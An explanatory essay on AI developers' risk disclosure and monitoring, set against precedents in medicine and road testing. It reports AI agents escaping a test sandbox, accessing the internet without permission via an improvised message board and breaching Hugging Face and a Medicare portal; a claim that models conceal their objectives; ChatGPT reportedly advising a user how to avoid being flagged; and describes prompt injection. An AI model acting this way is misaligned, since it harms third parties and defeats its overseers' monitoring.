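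Bhaskar Chakravorti wants Anthropic to write what he calls a Public Risk Statement, in addition to its prospectus. According to UA.News' *Bhaskar Chakravorti urges Anthropic to file AI public risk statement*, the statement would explain how people use the company's products, who may get hurt, who is responsible, and how those affected can seek compensation. It would also cover what has worked, including who checks the AI's output and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti points out that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills.

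He has a legal basis for this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a wider public benefit. Delaware, where it is registered, requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort rather than results.

The parts about responsibility and compensation are the best in the proposal, because they would help people hold the company to account. According to UA.News, Chakravorti estimates that a law that could have applied already existed in about four out of five of the 103 cases in his register of AI harms. If that's right, many victims still needed to know who was responsible and where to complain, and a page telling them would be more useful than further discussion of catastrophe.

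It's less clear that people could learn much about future harm from the statement. Chakravorti's examples of what the prospectus omits include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. None of these harms came from Anthropic's products. The Dutch tax authority was using its system years before Claude existed, and the Kenyan worker was labelling content for OpenAI. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it can't report on other organisations' failures, and that an outside register does this better.

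Anthropic would also be writing the statement with litigation in mind. In the prospectus, it warns investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. That shows that disclosure can help hold a company to account, but it also gives the company a reason to be vague. A voluntary statement would probably be another long list of things that could go wrong. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit, so a patient who found the statement inadequate could not make the company improve it.

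Even a perfect Public Risk Statement would leave the public unable to refuse, and Chakravorti doesn't pretend otherwise.

### What a patient could learn from a system card

System cards describe what a model can do, so they are closer to what a third party needs than a prospectus, which describes financial risks to shareholders. A patient would want to know how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, whether she is exposed to it, and what the developer doesn't know.

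The cards are most informative about how severe the harm could be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies the model's hacking abilities as Critical, the highest level on the company's own scale. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. Neither description includes an estimate of how many people might be hurt.

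On probability there is much less. OpenAI reports plenty of percentages, but they are test scores, and it warns that the error rates on its hardest test conversations don't represent average use. Take prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document that it will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in one of OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23% for the previous model, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. That's a big improvement. But if attempts were independent and each had that average chance, an attacker who made 330 of them would have a probability of

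1 − 0.9979^330 ≈ 50%

of succeeding at least once. To get from there to the risk of a hospital outage, a reader would also have to know how many people will try, how many will aim at hospitals, how often OpenAI's other safeguards will stop them, and how often a successful attack shuts anything down. OpenAI might be able to estimate some of these. A patient can't.

Anthropic uses words instead of numbers, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low". In its earlier card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised that rating from "very low", citing its increased uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A third party can learn from this that the company has become less confident. But "low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, which in the hospital example would mean 0.05 or 0.0005 expected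 deaths a year. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the longer document behind the rating, also use words. They describe unknown severe misalignment across all situations as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it, if it exists, as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

A patient would have even more trouble finding out whether the risk applies to her. The cards sort risks by the model's abilities, such as hacking or biology, not by who could be harmed. In the seven-point summary that opens the Astra card, OpenAI singles out users under 18 and users it has flagged as high-risk, but no group of people outside the service.

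To their credit, both companies publish unflattering findings. Anthropic reports that in tests without its usual additional safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models it compared. OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Six days after the release, it also expanded the card to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. That caveat is important, and anyone who read the card on the first day saw a weaker version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short web page that more people are likely to read, repeats the claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but leaves out the card's pointer to the limits of the tests.

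A patient also cannot compare the two models. "Critical" is a level on OpenAI's scale and "low" is a level on Anthropic's. Because the companies use different scales and run different tests, nobody could rank the models the way journalists ranked factories.

### What developers don't know or won't publish

Most of the figures come from the company that profits from the release. It designs the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish beyond the minimum that recent laws require. An outsider would struggle to catch even an honest mistake. OpenAI set up a test of health questions wrongly and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after the release.

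Outside testers help if the developer gives them access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as having tested the model before release. But the British government's AI Security Institute got no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The tests may also become less informative as models improve. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have got better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". More openness wouldn't make up for that decline, because a company can't disclose what it hasn't found out.

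Some of what developers know is commercially valuable, and the Toxics Release Inventory offers a model for disclosing risks while protecting such information. A factory can keep the exact name of a chemical secret if it can justify the secrecy, but it must still report the general kind of chemical and how much it released. Similarly, a developer could keep its training methods secret and still publish how likely it thinks an outage is and how it arrived at that figure.

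Developers have a better excuse for withholding information when publishing it would put people at risk than when it would hurt their business. A detailed account of how a model broke into a hospital's network would help the hospital fix the hole, but it would also help the next criminal get in. Bostrom (2011) calls such dangers information hazards, meaning risks that come from spreading true information. These hazards don't justify withholding everything, because attackers mainly want to know how to break in, while the public mainly wants to know how likely a break-in is, how many people it could hurt and who they are. The figure of 1 in 1,000 in the hospital example would be of little use to a criminal.

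A developer can privately warn hospitals about the dangerous details and give them time to repair their systems before it publishes anything. Security researchers routinely do this with software flaws. Private warnings work well for helping hospitals prepare, at least those the developer contacts. But patients can't contest a risk that only their hospital knows about, and the developer decides who is told.

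American chemical plants have faced this problem too. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must estimate how many people a worst-case accident could reach. The EPA planned to put these scenarios online, but security officials objected that terrorists could use them to choose targets. Congress restricted publication in 1999, and the government opened reading rooms where members of the public can look up a limited number of plants each month and take notes but not make copies. Few people are likely to bother, but a determined resident can find out what a nearby plant could do to her. A reading room opened by an AI developer couldn't yet do the same for a patient, because somebody would first have to produce a credible estimate of the risk.

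## Monitoring, and what it can and cannot prevent

Unlike a system card, monitoring could protect a patient on a ventilator who has never heard of the model. Premise 3, that monitoring keeps the risk within what the developer disclosed, relies on this protection. Whether the premise is true depends on how fast the harm happens and what the developer does after noticing it.

### Deployment as an experiment

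The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people haven't operated it enough to judge its risks and benefits from experience. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a display, was experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. A new frontier model seems to qualify too, since Anthropic has told investors that some capabilities may become known only after deployment.

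Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, its makers could easily change it but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it's hard to change. Better forecasting only partly solves this, so van de Poel wants developers to introduce the technology gradually, watch its effects and correct the technology as they learn. He regards this as an experiment on society in which the people exposed to the technology are experimental subjects, and medicine has long had rules about how to treat experimental subjects.

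He adapted three sets of these rules, including the Nuremberg Code, into 16 conditions for a responsible experiment with technology. The experimenters should first use every other reasonable way of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, and scale up deliberately so that mistakes stay small. They should monitor the risks, with due regard for privacy, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. Several conditions go well beyond monitoring. For example, a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and the subjects should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it.

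A developer that publishes a system card and monitors its model meets two of van de Poel's 16 conditions, or three if it is also able and willing to stop the model. Van de Poel doesn't intend the conditions as a checklist, and he thinks strong enough moral reasons can override any of them, so this count doesn't measure how acceptable a deployment is. But in his framework monitoring is part of a gradual introduction that somebody can reverse, and a developer can't adopt it without the rest.

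Gradual scaling also protects third parties to an AI deployment less than it protects participants in a drug trial. A drug tested on 100 people can poison at most 100 people, but if a developer sells a model with hacking abilities to only 100 customers, one of them could still use it to attack a hospital and put the same 50 million people at risk. Choosing a few trustworthy customers makes an attack less likely without reducing the harm it could do.

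Some philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right word. According to *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of articles on the subject, Kroes argues that control loses its standard meaning when applied to a whole system of technology and society. No developer has as much control over a deployment as a laboratory scientist has over what goes into an experiment and when it ends. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article on biofuels, notes that the word also suggests that somebody can stop the experiment, or that people can leave it, if the results are unacceptable. Nobody can stop a deployment once the developer has put the model's weights online for anyone to download.

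### Testing on people in the street

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) reports that Uber had switched off the car's built-in collision detection and emergency braking to test its own software. That software detected Herzberg but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and the car didn't brake. Uber had put a safety driver in the car to step in when the software failed like this, but the driver was distracted.

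Uber relied on the safety driver to monitor the car, and the driver had only seconds to act. If the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking had been switched on, Herzberg might have survived even though the driver was inattentive.

Millar and Heppner take three principles from medical research. The first is informed consent, including a meaningful chance to opt out. The second is a standard of care, which means people stay protected by safeguards that already work, just as patients in a drug trial normally get the best proven treatment rather than nothing. The third is adverse event reporting. Testers would record and publish harms, and an industry could agree to halt testing once harm passed a set threshold.

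The consent principle does little for third parties, since a pedestrian can't opt out of the traffic. The other two principles, a standard of care and a harm threshold agreed beforehand, suit third parties much better because they don't require the pedestrian to do anything. A standard of care would have kept the Volvo's automatic braking switched on. A threshold would spare a company from deciding how much harm is too much in the middle of a crisis, with money at stake. Millar and Heppner cite a count of 736 crashes since 2019, with 17 deaths, that involved Tesla's automated driving systems. Tesla had labelled many of these systems as unfinished test versions. The count doesn't show that the software caused the crashes, or that people would have driven better. But without a threshold, it's hard to judge whether 736 crashes were a reason to stop.

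### Learning from each release

OpenAI has defended its own version of gradual introduction, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that laboratory work can't predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so it has to learn from real use. It said it releases systems cautiously to a steadily widening group. Altman added in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition, unlike a sudden one, gives the public and governments time to understand what is happening and adapt.

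The argument that monitoring will catch problems is a good one for harms that are common and fairly small. If a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines, the developer will soon hear about it and can correct the model. The argument is much weaker for rare disasters, because a developer can go years without seeing one and learn almost nothing from that.

In the hospital example, suppose again that there is a 1% chance that the developer has misjudged its model, and that the true chance of an outage is 1 in 10 a year instead of 1 in 1,000. The model runs for a year without an outage. The probability that the developer has misjudged it is now

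(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.9%.

So a full year with no detected incidents has lowered the doubt only from 1% to 0.9%. By then the developer has probably released a newer model, and that year is even weaker evidence about the new one.

Near misses are more informative. In August 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, since a test may create stronger incentives for such actions than most customers do. But a developer that wants to learn from deployment should count near misses, because people will already have died by the time it can count outages.

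Iterative deployment also means that the people harmed by a failure are not the ones who benefit from what the developer learns. If an outage teaches the developer how to prevent the next one, later patients are safer, but this doesn't help the 50 who died, and they were never asked to take part.

### The delay before the harm stops

For monitoring to protect a third party, somebody has to complete a chain of six steps:

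1. Detect that something is wrong.
2. Attribute it to a particular model or customer.
3. Decide to act.
4. Stop the harm.
5. Notify the people affected, so that they can protect themselves.
6. Repair the damage.

If the harm builds up at a steady rate, each day of delay adds the same amount, and so

harm before stopping = harm rate × delay,

where the delay runs from the onset of the harm to the stop. It includes the time spent detecting, attributing and deciding. (If the rate changes from day to day, one adds up each day's harm instead.)

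Suppose the outage in the hospital example would kill five patients a day for ten days. The developer takes a day to notice the attack, half a day to trace it to its model, and another half to decide what to do and end it. The outage lasts two days, so 5 × 2 = 10 patients die instead of 50, and the collective risk falls from 0.05 to 0.01 expected deaths a year. A developer that could do this would have a good answer to most of the patients' complaint, though a fifth of the risk would remain.

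Now suppose that all 50 patients die in the first hour, when the ventilators fail. Monitoring with a delay of two days, or even two hours, would save none of them. Dividing the 50 deaths by ten days to get a "rate" would hide the fact that they all happened in the first hour.

Harm can also speed up. If an attack spreads from one hospital to another and the damage doubles each day, starting with one unit on the first day, the total after n days is 2ⁿ − 1. The total is 511 units after nine days and 1,023 after ten, so stopping the attack on the tenth day instead of the ninth roughly doubles the damage.

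The developer may not be able to stop the harm by closing a criminal's account, because a criminal who is already inside the hospital's network may no longer need the model. The hospital still has to restore its systems, which took most of the Romanian hospitals up to five days in 2024. Patients remain in danger until then, so the delay in the formula should run until the hospital recovers, not just until the developer closes the account. Some harm can't be repaired even after the hospital recovers and reschedules operations, because stolen medical records can't be made private again.

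Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses much of its ability to monitor and stop misuse. It can't see what people do with copies on their own computers, so it may not detect an attack or be able to attribute one. If it does learn of an attack, it can't cut off the attacker's access to the model. Hospitals may eventually fix the weakness that the model exploits, but that isn't part of the developer's monitoring. Testing before release therefore matters much more when the weights will be public, because the developer can't withhold the model afterward.

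### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to carry out these steps for its own agents, which are models that work through a task without a person directing each action. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurer. A few weeks later, other agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

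| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11 July |
| OpenAI detects it | By 12 August, while reviewing old runs | 19 July, after a security alert |
| OpenAI attributes it | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Somebody stops it | The agency takes the portal offline on 15 September | OpenAI starts halting the tests on 19 July |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | 10 September | By 21 July |

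The main attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so it had been over for six days when OpenAI's alert went off. Halting the tests may have protected OpenAI, whose own systems the agents were still attacking, but it didn't shorten the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

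OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the attack. An internal team noticed in late May that an agent was going online without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using the board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI cleaned up its systems and resumed testing, but the managers who handled the incident didn't understand what the message board meant. OpenAI has since admitted that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

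Detection worked several weeks ahead, but the company failed at the next steps. More alerts wouldn't obviously have helped. It might have helped to have a rule, like the thresholds Millar and Heppner suggest, that any unauthorised internet access stops the test until someone senior has investigated.

OpenAI's test also resembles Uber's handling of the Volvo's brakes, because OpenAI used weaker safeguards than it puts on its public models. It did so to find out what the models were capable of, which is a better reason than Uber's, since testing a model that refuses to attack anything shows little about how well it could attack. But safety then depended on keeping the model contained, and the containment failed. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

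Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. That scope excluded the missed warnings of May and June.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach, counting from 18 June. It took up to 55 days to find the incident in its records, then waited another four weeks before telling anybody in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

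The notice was an email, sent at 2.42 in the morning to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours, and it took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI can't be blamed for all of that delay, but a developer that relies on notifying people has to make sure they have received the notice.

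The breach seems to have done little harm. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the agency rated the impact as low. When the harm rate is close to zero, even an 84-day delay does little harm. But the low rate was luck, because OpenAI couldn't have known about it during the weeks it was unaware of the breach. If the agent had been copying patients' records every day, the same delay would have let it continue for 84 days.

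OpenAI can detect many incidents after they happen. It told the Australians it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search old records for similar incidents, and it has informed more than 100 organisations. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach otherwise. These notices help victims repair the damage and fix the security flaws. Australia is considering whether to make them compulsory, and OpenAI says it would welcome that.

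### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Monitoring should work best against harm that takes months to prepare, because the developer has time to act first. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Some facts are undisputed. OpenAI closed the shooter's account in June 2025 for violent content and didn't tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI maintains that what it saw in June 2025 didn't meet its threshold for calling the police, which is an imminent and credible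 risk of harm to others.

The remaining claims are allegations on which no court has ruled. By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own reviewers judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that complaints filed in September also allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the reviewers. Kwon denies that the head of that team had any part in the decision or that public relations was a factor. The province claims that a call to the police could have prevented the shooting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

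In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suits. It argues, among other things, that the Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech. It also says that after November 2025 her use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of her 10,000-plus messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

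On 3 December the judge refused to keep most of the chat records secret. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* quotes her as saying that "a central issue in these cases" is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. The ruling concerned public access to court records and doesn't make OpenAI liable. Global News also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the shooter, on her second account, how to avoid being flagged again. If the report is accurate, ChatGPT was undermining OpenAI's own monitoring.

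Even on the undisputed facts, the failure came after detection. OpenAI detected the danger, knew which account it came from, and closed it. But closing an account doesn't stop a person from hurting anybody, and here it didn't even keep her off ChatGPT. A ban without a call to the police may even make matters worse, because the company stops watching the one account it knew to be dangerous and nobody else starts watching the person who used it.

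Still, a call might not have saved anyone. The police would have had to find her, judge the threat serious, and have legal grounds to intervene, all eight months before she acted.

### A therapist's duty to protect

American law has dealt with a similar problem. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court accepted that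 confidentiality matters in therapy, but held that it does not apply when keeping it would endanger the public.

Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, compares this duty with OpenAI's position, and at least one plaintiff has relied on the duty in court. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Most people who learn of a danger have no legal duty to warn anyone, and Californian courts based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, so OpenAI may well win on that point.

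A company's lack of a licence is less convincing as a moral reply. Tarasoff had a claim to be warned because the psychologist knew something she couldn't know and could easily have told her. His diploma matters mainly because it made his judgement of the danger more reliable. A company that employs people to assess violent threats also has some of that reliability, though its reviewers see only text and have never met the user.

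The lack of a named victim gives OpenAI a stronger argument. Tarasoff was one identifiable woman. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court considered a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without warning the neighbourhood, and he killed a boy within a day. The court found the county had no duty to warn, partly because general warnings to a community would do little good. If no message mentioned the school in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had no particular family to warn. But it could still have called the police, who can investigate a threat without knowing the victim's name.

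The defence is also hard to reconcile with premise 3. A developer might justify a deployment to the public by saying that it monitors for harm, then tell a court that it owes third parties no duty to act on what it finds. These positions are legally consistent because companies often do more than the law requires. But the people at risk can't rely on monitoring that the developer is free to stop or ignore, and on Maheshwari and Nyholm's account they would remain at the developer's mercy.

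### What monitoring costs the users

Monitoring protects third parties by watching users, who have a claim to privacy. Two users have sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. People tell chatbots things they may not have told anyone else. If they expect a visit from the police, some who need help will stop asking for it. Opponents of the *Tarasoff* decision had the same worry about therapy. Eric Goldman, a law professor whom NPR interviewed, fears that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

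Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. An automatic monitor catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be dangerous. Reporting them all would overwhelm the police with cases involving harmless people, such as novelists and angry teenagers. If human reviewers first read the flagged conversations, cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 81 of the 90 real cases, the police would get about 1,081 reports, and about one in 13 would concern a real attacker.

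One in 13 seems high enough to justify a careful inquiry, but not an arrest. Some would disagree, and police would still visit 1,000 innocent people because of something they typed in private. That is a serious harm, but much less serious than one shooting, let alone 81.

Most of the intrusion also happens before anybody considers calling the police. To find the 90, the monitor has to scan the conversations of all 100 million users, and reviewers have to read the 100,000 or so that it flags. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to limit what a company scans and what its staff read, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about the few people whom trained reviewers, after reading their conversations, consider a credible threat to others.

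A stricter threshold means fewer false reports and more missed attackers. OpenAI requires the risk to be imminent as well as credible, which probably spares many harmless users a police visit. It also rules out reporting someone planning an attack for next year, even though police would have the most time to prevent that attack. Kwon says mental health and law enforcement experts help inform the policy, but the company still sets the threshold, and it has its own reasons not to become known for reporting its customers.

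## How medicine, spaceflight and road testing treat people who never consented

Medicine, spaceflight and road testing, like AI deployment, create risks that only some of the affected people have agreed to. A transplant patient can bring an animal virus home, a volunteer in a vaccine study can infect a partner, a rocket can fall on a house, and a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian. The people who run these activities have had to find a substitute for the consent they couldn't get, and some have been doing so for decades.

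### Pig organs and animal viruses

In xenotransplantation, surgeons give a person living cells, tissues or organs from an animal, now usually a genetically modified pig. The patient consents to this. But doctors have to suppress the patient's immune system to protect the transplant, which gives a pig virus a chance to adapt to humans. The virus could then spread to the patient's family, hospital staff and eventually strangers. Doctors might not recognise it for years, as happened with HIV.

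The danger began to look realistic in 1997, when researchers found that retroviruses built into pig DNA could infect human cells in a laboratory. That October, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted all trials using pig tissue until the companies running them could test for the virus and had rewritten their consent forms to mention it. The halt lasted five months, according to *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*.

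Bach, Fishman and colleagues (1998), in *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation*, called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation. They thought a patient's consent wasn't enough because the public shared the risk, and they wanted the public to deliberate about whether to take it. American trials resumed anyway, under stricter conditions.

In 2001 the CDC, the main US public health agency, published a guideline on those conditions. Under the guideline, recipients should accept monitoring for life, even if the organ fails and surgeons remove it. They should also report any unexplained illness, agree in advance to an autopsy, never donate blood, and let doctors store samples of their blood and tissue. Hospitals should keep the records and samples for 50 years, because some viruses take decades to cause disease. The guideline is not legally binding, but the FDA can refuse to let a trial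 start.

Under the guideline, a recipient's sexual partners, and household members who share a razor or toothbrush, should stop donating blood too, even though they never signed anything. The recipient is responsible for telling them about the risk and how to reduce it, with the hospital's help if the recipient wants it. This warning is more useful than a system card because a wife who hears it can buy her own razor and knows which symptoms to report. It doesn't help strangers who come near the recipient, such as passengers on the same bus.

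*Close contacts of xenograft recipients* (Hurst et al., 2024) points out that these contacts may face a higher risk than the general public without the protections that research participants get. One solution would be to require their consent before the operation. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf et al., 2026) reports the consensus of about 40 specialists from 14 countries, who rejected this rule because they thought it would hand a competent patient's decision to somebody else. They preferred to educate contacts and invite them to cooperate with monitoring. Jay Fishman, who had signed the 1998 call for a moratorium, led the group on infection.

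Hansson's veto problem doesn't explain this decision, because a patient has only a few close contacts and a doctor could easily ask them all. The specialists' worry makes sense because the patient may die without the organ, and it would be cruel to let an estranged husband decide. An AI developer can't use this argument as easily, since few of its customers would die without access to a new model. *Challenges in Paediatric Xenotransplantation* raises the question of where a consent requirement would end, since contacts keep meeting new people.

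### When the patient stops cooperating

Lifelong monitoring conflicts with the basic rule of research ethics that participants may leave a study at any time. If a recipient leaves, the researchers must stop taking blood for the study, and an infection could spread before anyone notices it.

Some authors have proposed a Ulysses contract, in which the patient agrees before the operation to give up the right to withdraw later. Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, objects that these contracts are meant for people who expect a period of impaired judgement, such as a psychiatric relapse. A transplant recipient who gets tired of blood tests may be thinking clearly.

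Denner, a virologist, thinks the dilemma hardly arises in practice. Recipients need drugs for life to stop their bodies rejecting the organ, so they have to keep seeing their doctors. Anyone who stopped taking the drugs would die and no longer endanger the public.

That is convincing for hearts but not for kidneys, because dialysis can keep a person alive without a working kidney. *The Future of Dialysis and Kidney Xenotransplantation* describes a New Hampshire man who lived with a pig kidney for 271 days. When it failed, surgeons removed it and he went back to dialysis, then received a human kidney 82 days later. He needed doctors throughout, but someone who stayed on dialysis could refuse tests for pig viruses and still live for years.

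A better answer is to separate the research from the public health duties, as *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* recommends. A recipient who withdrew consent and left the study would still have to cooperate with infection checks under public health law, much as health authorities can require a person with tuberculosis to get treatment. The article also recommends that the hospital and the sponsor agree before the operation on who will pay for lifelong monitoring, including if the sponsor pulls out. An AI developer that relies on monitoring should likewise be able to say who will pay for it if the developer retires the model or goes bankrupt.

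### The pig-kidney trials

Current trials are small. EXPAND, run by the American company United Therapeutics, begins with six recipients. The company reviews safety in stages, assesses each recipient after 24 weeks and plans to follow them for life. It reported the first transplant in October 2025. Its competitor eGenesis expects to begin a study in 2027 with 33 patients aged 50 to 70.

The safeguards seem to have worked so far. Hawthorne and colleagues report no evidence that an animal infection has passed to recipients of organs from carefully screened pigs, or to their close contacts. A 1999 study of 160 patients exposed to pig tissue also found no infections with pig retroviruses. But 160 patients are too few to rule out a small risk. If each patient had a 1.9% chance of infection, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none.

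Screening has also failed badly once. The first person to receive a pig's heart also received a pig virus, which contributed to his death. According to Denner, the team had screened for the virus with an unsuitable test, although better ones had existed since 2016. The screening was supposed to protect the patient's family and nurses too, and they were probably safe only because this virus doesn't infect human cells.

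The public deliberation that Bach and colleagues wanted has mostly not happened. The *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper* states that xenotransplantation carries a remote risk of a new pandemic, and that public engagement about the trials "has not been systematically undertaken". Kögel and Marckmann (2020), in *Xenotransplantation challenges us as a society*, describe an exception in which a group of citizens in Munich discussed xenotransplantation over three weekends and supported it on condition of strict regulation. Their conclusion is useful advice to a government, but a small group of citizens can't waive other people's claims.

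### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. The volunteers consent, but they may infect other people. Zika was an especially hard case because the worst harm could fall on the unborn child of a volunteer's partner. Most people who catch Zika have no symptoms, so a healthy volunteer runs a fairly low risk, but the virus can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* lists sex and mosquitoes among the ways it spreads.

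In 2017 an ethics panel set up by the US National Institutes of Health and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research concluded that such a trial could be ethical in principle but was premature, partly because scientists didn't know enough about how long volunteers would stay infectious and whom they might infect. The panel would have advised waiting even if every volunteer had given fully informed consent.

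US research regulations protect the people taking part in a study. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that the regulations set no specific limit on the risk to anyone else and don't require anyone else's consent. This is odd, because bystanders matter as much as volunteers and haven't consented to the risk.

The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman had drawn attention to the problem in 2005, in an article on medical research and bystanders. Two years later the philosopher Daniel Hausman asked whether ethics boards should deal with risks to third parties at all. His doubt has some merit, since factories and airlines also put third parties at risk and don't need an ethics board's approval. A board that reviews consent forms may also know little about how a virus spreads through a city. But if the board ignores bystanders, it's not clear who will consider them before the trial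 starts. Seema Shah, who chaired the Zika panel, and several colleagues argued in 2018 that research ethics needed to address bystanders explicitly, including whether a study was valuable enough to justify the risk to them.

Some ethicists want researchers to get consent from the particular people a volunteer might infect. Researchers can make this unnecessary by reducing the risk to those people to almost zero. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes keeping volunteers in a closed ward until they are no longer contagious. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* adds that researchers can reduce the risk by choosing where to run a study. Researchers have run malaria studies in cities without the mosquitoes that carry the disease, so a volunteer who went outside couldn't start an outbreak.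 At a 2023 meeting reported in *Fourth Controlled Human Infection Model (CHIM) meeting*, experts discussed a Zika study that would begin in countries where Zika doesn't normally spread. It would enrol only women, presumably because the virus can persist in semen for months.

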